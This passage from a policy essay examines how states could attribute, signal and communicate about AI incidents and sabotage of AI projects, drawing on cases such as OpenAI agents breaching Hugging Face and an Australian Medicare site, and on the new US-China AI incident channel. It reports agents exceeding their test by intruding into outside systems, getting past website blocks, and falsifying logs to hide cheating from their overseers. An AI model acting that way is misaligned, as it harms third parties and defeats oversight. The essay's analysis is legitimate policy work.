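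OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate unusual activity in their own research network. On July 20 they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and they warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on July 21.

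OpenAI had missed earlier chances to find out. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected agents probing the company's research network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that the test did not need to stop.

On June 18 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got past blocks on an Australian government website, and the government did not notice. The website publishes statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, during a review of past agent activity, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

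On September 10, 84 days after the intrusion (Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*), OpenAI told the agency that runs the website. It sent the warning at 2.42 a.m. to an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They found it on the afternoon of September 11 and confirmed the weakness on September 15. That evening the agency informed Australia's signals intelligence service and took the website offline. The prime minister's office heard on September 19.

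Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public the following week and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". OpenAI said it had needed the time between discovery and notification for "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the government also began a forensic investigation, partly to check whether the agent had affected other official systems.

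### What would Beijing have thought?

Australia is an American ally and Hugging Face is an American company, so neither had much reason to see the intrusion as an act of war. Suppose the agents had instead entered a Chinese government network in June, and Chinese investigators had noticed immediately. Within days they might have established that the intrusion was real and that it came from American machines operated by OpenAI. They would have had no direct evidence that Washington had ordered it, but they might not have thought they needed any, given how some Chinese military writers had regarded AlphaGo.

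The US government could truthfully have denied ordering the operation. But for weeks its officials could not have explained to Beijing what had happened, because OpenAI had not yet found the intrusion.

The agents' behaviour could have increased the suspicion. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Rid and Buchanan treat such efforts as a clue to an intruder's intentions and fear of reprisal. But according to OpenAI's report, models sometimes altered records to keep the test from revealing their cheating. A foreign investigator who saw only the altered records would have little reason to consider that motive.

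Other facts could make Beijing's response calmer. An intelligence service would probably not attack from servers traceable to OpenAI, and a medical statistics portal is a strange target for a first strike. Beijing also knows from the disclosures of 2026 that such accidents happen, so it might believe an innocent explanation more readily. But the same disclosures make it easier for a government that orders a deliberate attack to blame an agent.

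Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that AI incidents are either accidents during research or deliberate attacks. A victim may not be able to tell which it is facing while it decides how to respond. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents entered sensitive infrastructure.

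The most useful evidence would be the instructions the company gave its agents and the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. OpenAI found that its models' written reasoning was "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive. But all of this evidence is on the company's servers, so China would have to ask the suspect for it and then decide whether it was genuine.

### False flags

In a false-flag operation, the attacker leaves evidence that points to someone else. During the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, hackers disrupted the organisers' computers with a program made to look like the work of North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky exposed the deception within weeks, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

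AI gives an attacker more ways to make another state look responsible. A third country that wanted to set the United States and China against each other could rent American servers, run an American model on them and attack a Chinese laboratory. China could identify the model and still not know who had used it. Hugging Face could not tell at first whether its attacker had misused a commercial model or used an open model that anyone can download.

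Most false flags would probably fail if investigators had enough time and several kinds of intelligence. A government's private conversations are much harder to fake than the language settings in a piece of code. In a crisis, though, the deception may only have to last a few days.

### Should the victim accuse anyone publicly?

A public accusation can deter further attacks by showing the attacker that it cannot stay hidden. It can also justify a measured response, such as sanctions or criminal charges, which might look like unprovoked hostility if the government kept the attack secret. Rid and Buchanan add that publishing the evidence lets outside experts test and improve it, and lets other likely targets protect themselves.

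Exposure can interrupt an operation. In 2014, the operators of a Spanish-language spying campaign dismantled it within an hour after Kaspersky published a report about it. When the security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese military hacking unit in 2013, the activity described in its report stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level until nearly 160 days after publication. Both cases involved spying, though, and the Chinese unit later resumed operations. Rid and Buchanan also worry that states will stop fearing exposure if nothing happens to those who are caught.

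Silence can help both sides avoid a wider conflict. The political scientist Austin Carson gives the example of the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft. Moscow hid its role partly to avoid a larger war. American leaders knew about the pilots but kept quiet because they feared that publicity would create pressure to attack the Soviet Union. Carson argues that enemies can cooperate in this way without an agreement, because each sees that the other is also trying to limit the war.

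A government that discovered sabotage of an AI project could similarly repair the damage, confront the other side in private and avoid a public demand for revenge. If it decided not to retaliate, nobody could accuse it of backing down.

Keeping the secret would be harder than it was in Korea, because private companies own most AI projects and are often the first to know. Hugging Face published its account three days after the intrusion ended. In the Medicare case, ministerial staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, and an official planned to ask the company not to publish unless both agreed. Silence also leaves other laboratories exposed to the same attack, and if the news leaks later, the public may be angry about the concealment as well as the sabotage.

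Hinting at who carried out an attack is a poor compromise. In a 2012 speech, US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta described the cyberattack on Saudi Arabia's state oil company and mentioned Iran's activities in cyberspace a few paragraphs later. The press widely took this as an accusation. The speech raised tension with Iran, but it didn't persuade anyone who doubted the link, because Panetta had given no evidence for it.

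In the first days after an AI failure, when an accusation may have only a 17 percent chance of being right, a government should usually wait before accusing anyone publicly. It can still publish its case a month later, but a mistaken accusation is very hard to withdraw once the public and allies have reacted. Waiting is harder to justify if the attack is still going on and other owners need details to defend themselves. Even then, the government can release technical warnings without naming a suspect. When it does name one, Rid and Buchanan recommend that it state how confident it is and what it does not know.

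### An investigator both sides could believe

Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to trust an investigation run by the other. In 2017 RAND researchers proposed an international consortium of technical and policy experts, without government members, to investigate major cyberattacks and publish its findings. Such a group would have less reason than a government to blame a particular country. But it would lack the intercepted messages and informants' reports that often reveal who gave the orders, and intelligence services might refuse to share them for fear of exposing their sources.

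The victim or the suspect may also control what outsiders can see. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its agents' behaviour, and they published their analysis. But OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excluded the June alert, after which staff had let the test continue. A foreign government would probably want a broader investigation whose scope the suspect had no role in setting.

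An investigation by experts from several countries may still fail to persuade the accused state. After an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* in March 2010, South Korea invited specialists from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden to help investigate. Within two months, the investigators concluded that a North Korean torpedo had caused the explosion. North Korea denied it, and China never endorsed the finding.

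American and Chinese specialists might agree more easily if they tried only to establish whether a failure was an attack and which machines took part, and left the question of government orders to their intelligence services. They would need the system's activity records but not necessarily its model weights, so the company would risk fewer of its secrets. The company could also give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of those records as soon as it noticed the incident. Any later change to the records would produce a different fingerprint, so the company could show that nobody had edited them during the dispute. The fingerprint would not reveal earlier tampering, which matters when the suspects include agents that falsify logs.

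## How can the acting state show that its aims are limited?

A government that knows who sabotaged its AI project still has to guess what the saboteur will do next. A state that wanted only to delay one training run would say so, but a state preparing for war might say the same thing to delay the victim's mobilization.

### What makes a signal believable

*The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, distinguishes indices from messages that have only an agreed meaning, such as diplomatic notes. A state can write a reassuring note whatever it intends. An index is behaviour that observers expect to be hard to fake, because they think it is tied to the state's real abilities or intentions.

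Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways a government can make a message more believable. It can sink costs by paying for something immediately, such as mobilising troops. It can also tie its hands by exposing itself to a later penalty if it breaks its word, usually through a public commitment that its own voters would punish it for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely.

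Fearon focused mainly on how states show they are willing to fight. A state with limited aims has a different problem, since mobilising troops would only alarm a victim that already fears invasion. To show that its aims are limited, the acting state needs to accept a loss that a state with larger aims would refuse.

Suppose the attacker stops for a month after sabotaging one data centre. If it planned nothing more, the pause costs it 2. If it planned a long campaign, the pause costs it 30, because the victim will use the month to search its networks for hostile code. Being believed is worth 10 to the attacker in either case, since the victim then won't retaliate. Only the attacker with limited aims will pause, so the victim can learn something from the pause. But an attacker planning a war may gain much more from being believed, because an unprepared victim is easier to defeat. If being believed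 is worth 40 to that attacker, it will pause too, and the victim learns nothing. (The numbers are invented.)

### Threats need assurances

A government may sabotage a rival's AI project and threaten more sabotage unless the rival abandons it. Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that for such a threat to work, the rival must believe both the threat and an accompanying assurance that the attacker will leave it alone if it stops.

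In simplified form, the rival gives in if

(t − a) × D > S

Suppose another attack would do the rival damage D of 100, and the rival would lose S of 30 by stopping. If the chance of another attack is 90 percent when the rival continues (t) and 10 percent when it stops (a), stopping saves the rival an expected 80, so it stops. If a is 70 percent, stopping saves only 20, so the rival continues even though it is then almost sure to be attacked again. Raising t to 100 percent would increase the saving only to 30, which still does not exceed S. The attacker would do better to make its assurance that it will not attack if the rival stops more believable, which lowers a.

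Steps that make a state's threats more believable can undermine its promise to hold back if the rival complies. For example, hidden code throughout a rival's networks makes a threat of further sabotage more believable, but it also suggests that the attacker intends to use the code whatever the rival does.

Broken agreements weaken assurances too. In November 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said he had not answered a letter from US Vice President JD Vance about reviving negotiations. Gulf News' *Iran's stark warning to Trump* reports his reason, which was that Vance had signed an earlier agreement and President Trump had then torn it up. Rezaei had reasons to blame Washington, so his account is one-sided. But a government that holds this view will give little weight to a promise not to attack its AI project again.

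### What could an attacker do to limit an attack?

An attacker could try to show that its aims are limited by choosing effects it can undo. For example, it might lock the files in a data centre instead of deleting them, then hand over the key. A state that wanted to cripple its rival for years would prefer lasting damage. But the victim cannot know that the damage is reversible until the attacker reverses it, and by then the victim may have retaliated. Temporary damage would also suit a state planning an invasion, which might need the other side's computers disabled for only a few hours. Even after restoring the machines, the attacker could probably disable them again.

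The acting state could stop only the machines that train the model and leave military and civilian services running. This takes more preparation than shutting down the whole site, and the attacker gives up some military advantage. If the attack works as planned, hospitals and commanders notice nothing. The victim's investigators may still be alarmed, because an attacker that avoided every military server must have known which servers were military. They could conclude that the attacker had mapped the site for a later attack, or that it had tried to reach the military servers and failed.

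Stopping after one act can suggest limited aims, because an attacker with larger plans would be giving the victim time to repair the damage and strengthen its defences. But nobody can tell on the first day that an attack is over. The victim might think that the attacker has lost its access or is assessing the damage before continuing. In March 2026 Trump put off his threatened strikes on Iranian power plants to allow five days of talks. Iranian officials publicly dismissed the delay as a ploy ahead of further attacks, according to Solomon, in *Trump delays energy strikes, but Iran's infrastructure is already battered*. They may have privately thought otherwise, but their public reaction shows that an enemy can easily portray a pause as a trick.

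The attacker could say what would make it stop. For example, it could promise to take no further action if the rival keeps a particular cluster of chips switched off until the two governments have met. Satellites could detect whether the site was still giving off heat, which would give both sides some evidence of compliance. A demand to "stop developing dangerous AI" would be much worse, since the rival couldn't tell when it had done enough. Even a precise demand may look like the first of many. A public demand makes giving in humiliating, while a private one is easier for the attacker to deny or change later. The attacker can't make any demand while it stays anonymous, as on the covert steps of MAIM's ladder.

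These limits are more convincing together. Reversible damage followed by silence could be the start of something larger. If the attacker instead announces when it will restore the machines and then does so on that date, the victim has seen it keep a promise it could have broken.

### Showing a weapon can mean losing it

Unlike a missile, secret access to a rival's network becomes useless once a state reveals it, because the rival will look for the access and close it. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Brendan Green and Austin Long, 2020) examines military capabilities that lose much of their value once the enemy knows about them. It argues that states reveal such capabilities more readily when they have others that can do the same job and when the enemy would struggle to develop a defence. Access to a leading AI laboratory would often meet neither condition, because it may be the only access the state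 has and the laboratory might need only days to remove it.

Hiding the capability causes a different problem, which *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2017) describes in the case of hacking an enemy's nuclear command systems. The attacker knows that the enemy's weapons may not work, but the enemy believes they do and bargains accordingly, so each side expects the other to back down. Something similar could happen if China secretly sabotaged a model that the US military relied on. Beijing might take more risks in a crisis than Washington thought sensible, and Washington would not know why.

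A hidden attack also doesn't clearly show that the attacker's aims are limited. Engineers who blame a failed training run on faulty chips will not notice that the attacker spared hospital servers. If they discover the sabotage a year later, they will have to guess what the attacker intended, and relations may be much worse by then.

The acting state can reveal some of its capabilities. It could admit to an operation that has already ended its access, or privately return a harmless file taken from a network to prove that it was once inside. Neither shows that it can still get in. The other side might pay attention anyway, since a state that got in once may have found another way in.

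After sabotaging a training run, the attacker could signal that its aims are limited by telling the victim where it hid its code and how to remove it. A state planning further sabotage would be reluctant to lose the use of that code, so disclosing it is evidence of limited aims. The evidence would be weaker if the victim suspected that the attacker had kept other ways in. Disclosure would also remove any doubt about who was responsible, and a government that could have ignored an unexplained fault might then feel obliged to respond.

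### Israel's silence about Syria's reactor

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a partly built reactor in eastern Syria, and Israel did not announce the strike. Syria had not reported the reactor to the International Atomic Energy Agency, in violation of its commitments. According to Ynet, Israeli officials expected President Bashar al-Assad to hide the loss to avoid further trouble and humiliation, as long as Israel did not boast about the raid. Lawfare describes the plan as a small, targeted strike that would let Assad deny that he had a nuclear programme and refrain from a military response.

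Israel signalled limited aims in two ways in its 2007 raid on Syria. Its aircraft hit one site and left, which suggested that Israel was not beginning a war. Israel also said nothing afterwards, giving up the prestige of a public success. But it did not rely on Assad understanding these signals, and DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007* reports that Israel's armed forces prepared for retaliation.

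After Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, Assad first claimed that Syrian defences had driven the aircraft away, then changed his account. The Israeli and US governments kept almost all information about the raid from the press for seven months. In April 2008 the CIA released a 12-minute video and gave a long briefing on the reactor, but foreign governments still said little, according to Arms Control Association's *Israel’s Airstrike on Syria’s Reactor*. The publicity did not provoke a Syrian attack. Israel acknowledged the raid in March 2018, and CTech's *Israel Confirms 2007 Attack on Syrian Nuclear Reactor* reports that Syria had not retaliated in more than ten years.

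This record fits Israel's plan but does not prove that silence prevented retaliation. Syria was much weaker than Israel and might have held back even if Israel had announced the strike. Iraq, busy with its war against Iran, had not retaliated for the Osirak raid even though Israel openly claimed it. Assad's reasoning remains unknown, and the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Bashar Assad’s Deafening Silence* notes that he has never admitted trying to build a reactor.

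Silence might work less well after an attack on AI. Assad wanted to hide the reactor as much as Israel wanted to hide the raid. A company training a model usually breaks no international rule, so its government has less to hide, and its investors and customers may demand an explanation. A secret military AI project would be more like the Syrian reactor.

### Iran's notice before Al Udeid

On June 23, 2025, Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, the large US air base in Qatar, in response to the US bombing of three Iranian nuclear sites. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, Iran fired one missile for each bomb the United States had dropped and sent a warning through Qatar. The institute concluded that Iran was apparently trying both to restore deterrence and to prevent further escalation.

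By warning Washington, Iran gave up its best chance of killing American troops or destroying aircraft on the ground, which a state seeking a larger war would have wanted to keep. Matching the number of bombs suggested that Iran regarded its retaliation as complete. Doha News reports that the Revolutionary Guards named the attack Operation Annunciation of Victory and called it a response to "blatant military aggression", so Iranians heard a defiant message even though Iran had warned Washington.

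Air defences intercepted nearly all of the 14 missiles, and nobody was hurt. Trump thanked Iran for the "early notice" and, later that day, announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel, according to Fortune (2025).

Trump may have wanted to end the fighting anyway. The Pentagon was also tracking the threat before the attack, so American forces might have avoided casualties without Iran's warning. The details of the warning are uncertain too. At first Trump did not say how it had arrived or how long before the attack, according to CBS News' *Trump says Iran gave "early notice" about counterstrikes on U.S. base*. Ten days later he told a rally that Iran had called him, asked to take 14 shots and given the exact time, as TRT World (2025) reports. That account is hard to reconcile with a message sent through Qatar, and Trump was entertaining a crowd when he gave it.

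Trump also called Iran's attack on Al Udeid "very weak". He may have said so to justify not responding, but after any limited attack, the other side may mistake restraint for inability and feel freer to strike again. The United States did attack Iran again eight months later, though nobody has shown that Iran's mild response encouraged it.

A state trying to stop a training run could not easily copy Iran's approach. A few hours' notice would let the staff leave the building, but it would also give them time to send the partly trained weights to another site.

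### Iran's threat to Stargate

Iran threatened an AI site that it had not yet attacked, the Stargate data centre that OpenAI and its partners were building in Abu Dhabi. On April 3, 2026, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of the Revolutionary Guards published a video with satellite images of the site. *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* (Tarre, 2026) reports that he threatened retaliation "should the USA proceed with its threats" against Iran's power plants. The Guards had not previously named the site, according to TNW's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

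Iran's threat had a clear trigger, because both governments would know if American bombs hit a power plant. It was also easy to believe. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) argues that it was more than rhetoric because the Revolutionary Guards had already struck commercial data centres.

The assurance was much weaker. The video implied that Iran would spare Stargate if the United States spared the power plants, but Iran had hit Amazon's data centres in March without setting any such condition. Iran justifies its later threats with the same claim of military use that it made about the Bahrain site, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : l'Iran promet des surprises aux USA en cas de reprise* (2026). If Iran considers a data centre a military target, it has a reason to attack it even if the United States spares the power plants.

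On April 7, less than two hours before his own deadline, Trump held off strikes on power plants and other civilian targets, Fortune (2026) reports. He made this conditional on a two-week ceasefire and the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route for much of the world's oil. In *President Trump Provides a Statement on a Temporary Ceasefire with Iran*, his other reasons included a request from Pakistan's leaders and his claim that the United States had already met its military objectives. He did not mention Stargate, the unfinished data centre that Iran had threatened. The threat may still have influenced him, since a president would be unlikely to admit that a threat had worked. But Iran had also threatened other infrastructure in the region, and nobody can tell how much the threat to Stargate added.

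The ceasefire broke down in July. Trump again threatened power plants, and Iran's military headquarters now promised to destroy "all the infrastructure in the region", according to The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 139*. American strikes then reportedly hit Iranian energy facilities (Mother Jones, *War's escalation in Iran is an attack on civilians’ basic needs*, 2026). Iran attacked power and desalination plants in Kuwait on four consecutive days, according to Sio's *Kuwait reports Iranian strikes on power, water desalination plants* (2026). Iran is not known to have attacked Stargate. It may have been bluffing about the site, doubted that its missiles would get through, or decided that the American strikes had not met its condition. It may also have thought that attacking Kuwait's desalination plants would hurt more, since they supply about 90 percent of the country's water.

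By autumn the condition had become vaguer. In October Rezaei said Iran had "not yet included" AI facilities in its target list but would destroy many of them if war resumed, according to Fakti's *Iran threatens to strike US technology infrastructure*. The first claim was hard to reconcile with the April video and the Guards' published list of American technology companies. On November 30 Cook (2026), in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, reported a similar threat if the White House ordered new strikes of any kind. The United States could have met the April condition by sparing one type of target, but to meet the later one it would have to give up all military action against Iran.

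Rezaei also claimed that attacks on the data centres could cause an economic crisis worse than the Great Depression. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* notes that he offered no evidence and that much of the American AI industry is elsewhere. Such exaggeration can make even a limited threat look like a wish to do unlimited harm.

The UAE meanwhile began to make its data centres harder to attack. In September, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported that the country would probably spread its planned 5-gigawatt AI campus over several sites. Officials were considering air defences, underground buildings and halls inside mountains for the most sensitive data. They had begun the review soon after Iran started firing at its Gulf neighbours, so the April video cannot have prompted it. Work on Stargate, the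 first phase of the campus, was due to continue with added protection.

Stargate's location could still cause a misunderstanding. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked by Iran during the war. A missile aimed at the base could hit the data centre instead, and after the April video few people in Washington would believe the hit was an accident.

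## When does warning the other side reduce the danger?

A government that says a stray missile was an accident is more likely to be believed if the other side hears this before settling on its own explanation.

Governments could send each other three kinds of messages about AI. A government sends an incident notice to report that an AI system from its own country has escaped or misbehaved. It sends an advance notice to announce that it is about to act against a system on the other's territory. It sends a closing notice to admit that it has acted and promise that the act is over.

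### Admitting an accident

On March 9, 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that crashed in Pakistan without hurting anyone. The two armies had a hotline, but India did not explain the launch until two days later, after Pakistan had made it public. Pakistani forces had tracked the missile in flight and could have taken it for an attack.

An incident notice can prevent that mistake. It can also help the victim repair the damage, because the owner of a runaway agent may know which accounts it used and how to stop it.

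A state that sends a warning has to admit a failure, perhaps to a rival that will demand compensation. It may also reveal what its best models can do, or alert the rival to a weakness in its networks that it had missed. Australia, for example, did not notice the OpenAI agent on its Medicare statistics site. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese ministry's network unnoticed, some officials in Washington would want to keep quiet so their spies could use the same way in.

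### Warning of an attack

In April 2017 the United States warned Russia over a military line before firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base where Russian troops were stationed. No Russians are known to have died. A witness told ABC News that the Syrians had moved people and equipment out beforehand, so they may have heard about the warning too.

Giving warning is riskier for the attacker when the target is an AI project than when it is a building or a machine, because staff can copy the model to another site before the attack. A finished model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which staff could transfer in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. The files for a partly trained model can be ten times larger because they include data needed to resume training, and copying files of that size would take over two hours. The owner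 could also use the warning to move work elsewhere or prepare to retaliate.

In simplified form, and leaving aside the lives it saves, warning is worthwhile for the attacker if

r × E > s × B

A warning is worth giving if rE is greater than sB, where r is how much the warning lowers the chance of major escalation, E is the loss from that escalation, s is how much the warning lowers the attack's chance of success, and B is the benefit of a successful attack. In the earlier invented example of a preventive strike, B was 6 and E was 200. If a day's warning cut the chance of success from 80 to 30 percent, the attacker's expected benefit would fall by 3, so the warning would have to lower the chance of major escalation by more than 1.5 percentage points. If the owner already kept copies of the weights elsewhere, the warning might lower the chance of success by only 10 points, and any reduction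 in the chance of escalation above 0.3 points would be enough.

Sometimes the country most likely to misread an attack is not the target, and the attacker can warn it without alerting the target. On November 21, 2024, Russia fired a new type of nuclear-capable missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said it had notified the United States about 30 minutes earlier. A state that bombed a data centre in a third country could similarly warn the other nuclear powers, though one of them might pass the warning on to the target. If the United States attacked a site in China, however, it would most need to reassure the Chinese government, which would also be best able to thwart the attack.

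The least dangerous way to give advance notice is to make a request, such as asking the host to shut down certain servers by noon and saying what the government will do otherwise. This also comes close to what the law usually expects before a countermeasure. A request suits cases where a system is out of control and the host wants it stopped too, but a host that values the project will probably use the time before the deadline to protect it.

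### Saying that it is over

On January 8, 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, to avenge the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iran's foreign minister soon wrote that his country had "concluded" its proportionate response and did not seek war. More than 100 American soldiers suffered brain injuries, but Trump did not retaliate with force. Five years later, Iran took a similar approach at Al Udeid, but gave a warning first.

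After a state sends a closing notice, it still has to wait to learn whether the other side accepts it. A few hours after Iran's missile attack, an Iranian air defence crew on alert for an American reply shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

After covertly sabotaging an AI project, a state could tell the victim that the operation is over. This might stop the victim from treating the damage as the first stage of a war. But the message would also identify the saboteur, which would create a crisis if the victim's engineers were still blaming faulty chips. The saboteur might therefore prepare the message but send it only once the victim seems to have found the sabotage. To know when that happens, the saboteur has to keep watching the victim's network, which makes its claim that the operation is over harder to believe.

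### Hotlines that worked

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct text link between Washington and Moscow. Operators tested it every hour, so there was always someone at each end.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow was useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, the United States sent aircraft from a carrier to investigate. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that this was the flight's only purpose, and Kosygin passed the message to Egypt. But two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria, and Johnson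 moved his fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

In a September 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They also agreed to report unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems or their communications. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side could ask the other for information. The agreement is the closest model for an AI incident line because it covers accidents, suspected interference and requests for information.

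In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch, including the date, launch area and area of impact. Officials send these notices so often that the procedure stays familiar. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep sending them.

A warning helps only if it reaches the people watching for an attack. Norway told Russia several weeks in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket in January 1995, but the message never got to the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile attack, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear strike.

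In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to also use their nuclear risk centres to pass messages about cyber incidents, and set up a telephone line between senior officials to discuss them. On October 31, 2016, the Obama administration used the centres to tell Moscow to stop interfering in the American election. Russia's reply was reportedly noncommittal. Voting passed without the attacks on election systems that officials had feared, but nobody can tell whether the message helped. Russia already knew what its hackers were doing, so the message could serve only as a warning, and the stolen emails were already public.

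### Calls that China did not take

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. American diplomats called Chinese officials for hours without an answer, and China held the crew of 24 for eleven days. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. The Chinese ministry later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

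The American and Chinese defence ministries had had a telephone link since 2008, so equipment was not the problem in 2023. American officials tend to see a hotline as most useful when relations are worst, while Chinese officials have often treated a conversation as something the other side must earn by behaving properly. A Chinese officer may also be unwilling to speak before the Communist Party's leaders have decided what happened. Taking a call during a dispute over American patrols near China might also seem to accept that the patrols are normal.

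China does sometimes answer crisis calls. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared a US attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called his Chinese counterpart to reassure him that none was coming, and the Chinese general took the call. Milley did not ask for an explanation or apology.

This suggests that an AI hotline would work better when Washington is the one admitting fault. Beijing would have good reason to take a call in which Washington admitted that an American AI agent had caused damage in China. A Chinese official would need permission to admit that a Chinese agent had damaged an American hospital, so that call might come much later. Routine messages about minor incidents would help, because officials would not have to decide in the middle of a crisis whether using the hotline was a concession.

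### The US-China AI incident channel

American and Chinese officials discussed AI at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced plans for a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent later met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan, on September 20, and proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. The American side kept chip export controls out of the talks. Xinhua's summary mentioned AI but contained no response to the proposal.

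The United States and China reached an agreement within a week. The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on September 25, at the end of Xi's state visit. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), it announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet does not define an incident.

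Beijing published its own list of results the next day. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) gives the channel one sentence, in the same item as a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House had written that both leaders agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text uses "AI". It also places the next exchange in November, while the American version has "by November". These differences are small, but governments that use different names for the technology may also disagree about what counts as an incident.

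In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that either government would swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. By November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would qualify as an incident or what should happen after an alert.

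Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the American chip rule. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent described the results to CNBC the next day, stressing an understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* again describes Bessent's dialogue with He as a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI threats, but neither government is known to have published a procedure for this. They could publish one when Trump and Xi meet again, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* expects to happen at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

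The channel's published terms do not provide for notice of an attack. As Bessent describes it, a government would use the channel to report trouble with its own models. Neither government's text would require Washington to tell Beijing before or after disabling a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The Chinese phrase "AI incidents" is broad enough to include an attack, and nothing prevents an official from using the channel to report one. But the recipient would have no agreed instructions on whom to alert or what to ask.

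A military line might suit advance and closing notices better. Bessent and He mainly handle trade, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could also interrupt the AI channel. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China cancelled talks on several unrelated subjects. The US and Chinese armed forces agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to the Chinese ministry.

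### What counts as an incident, and who reports it?

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

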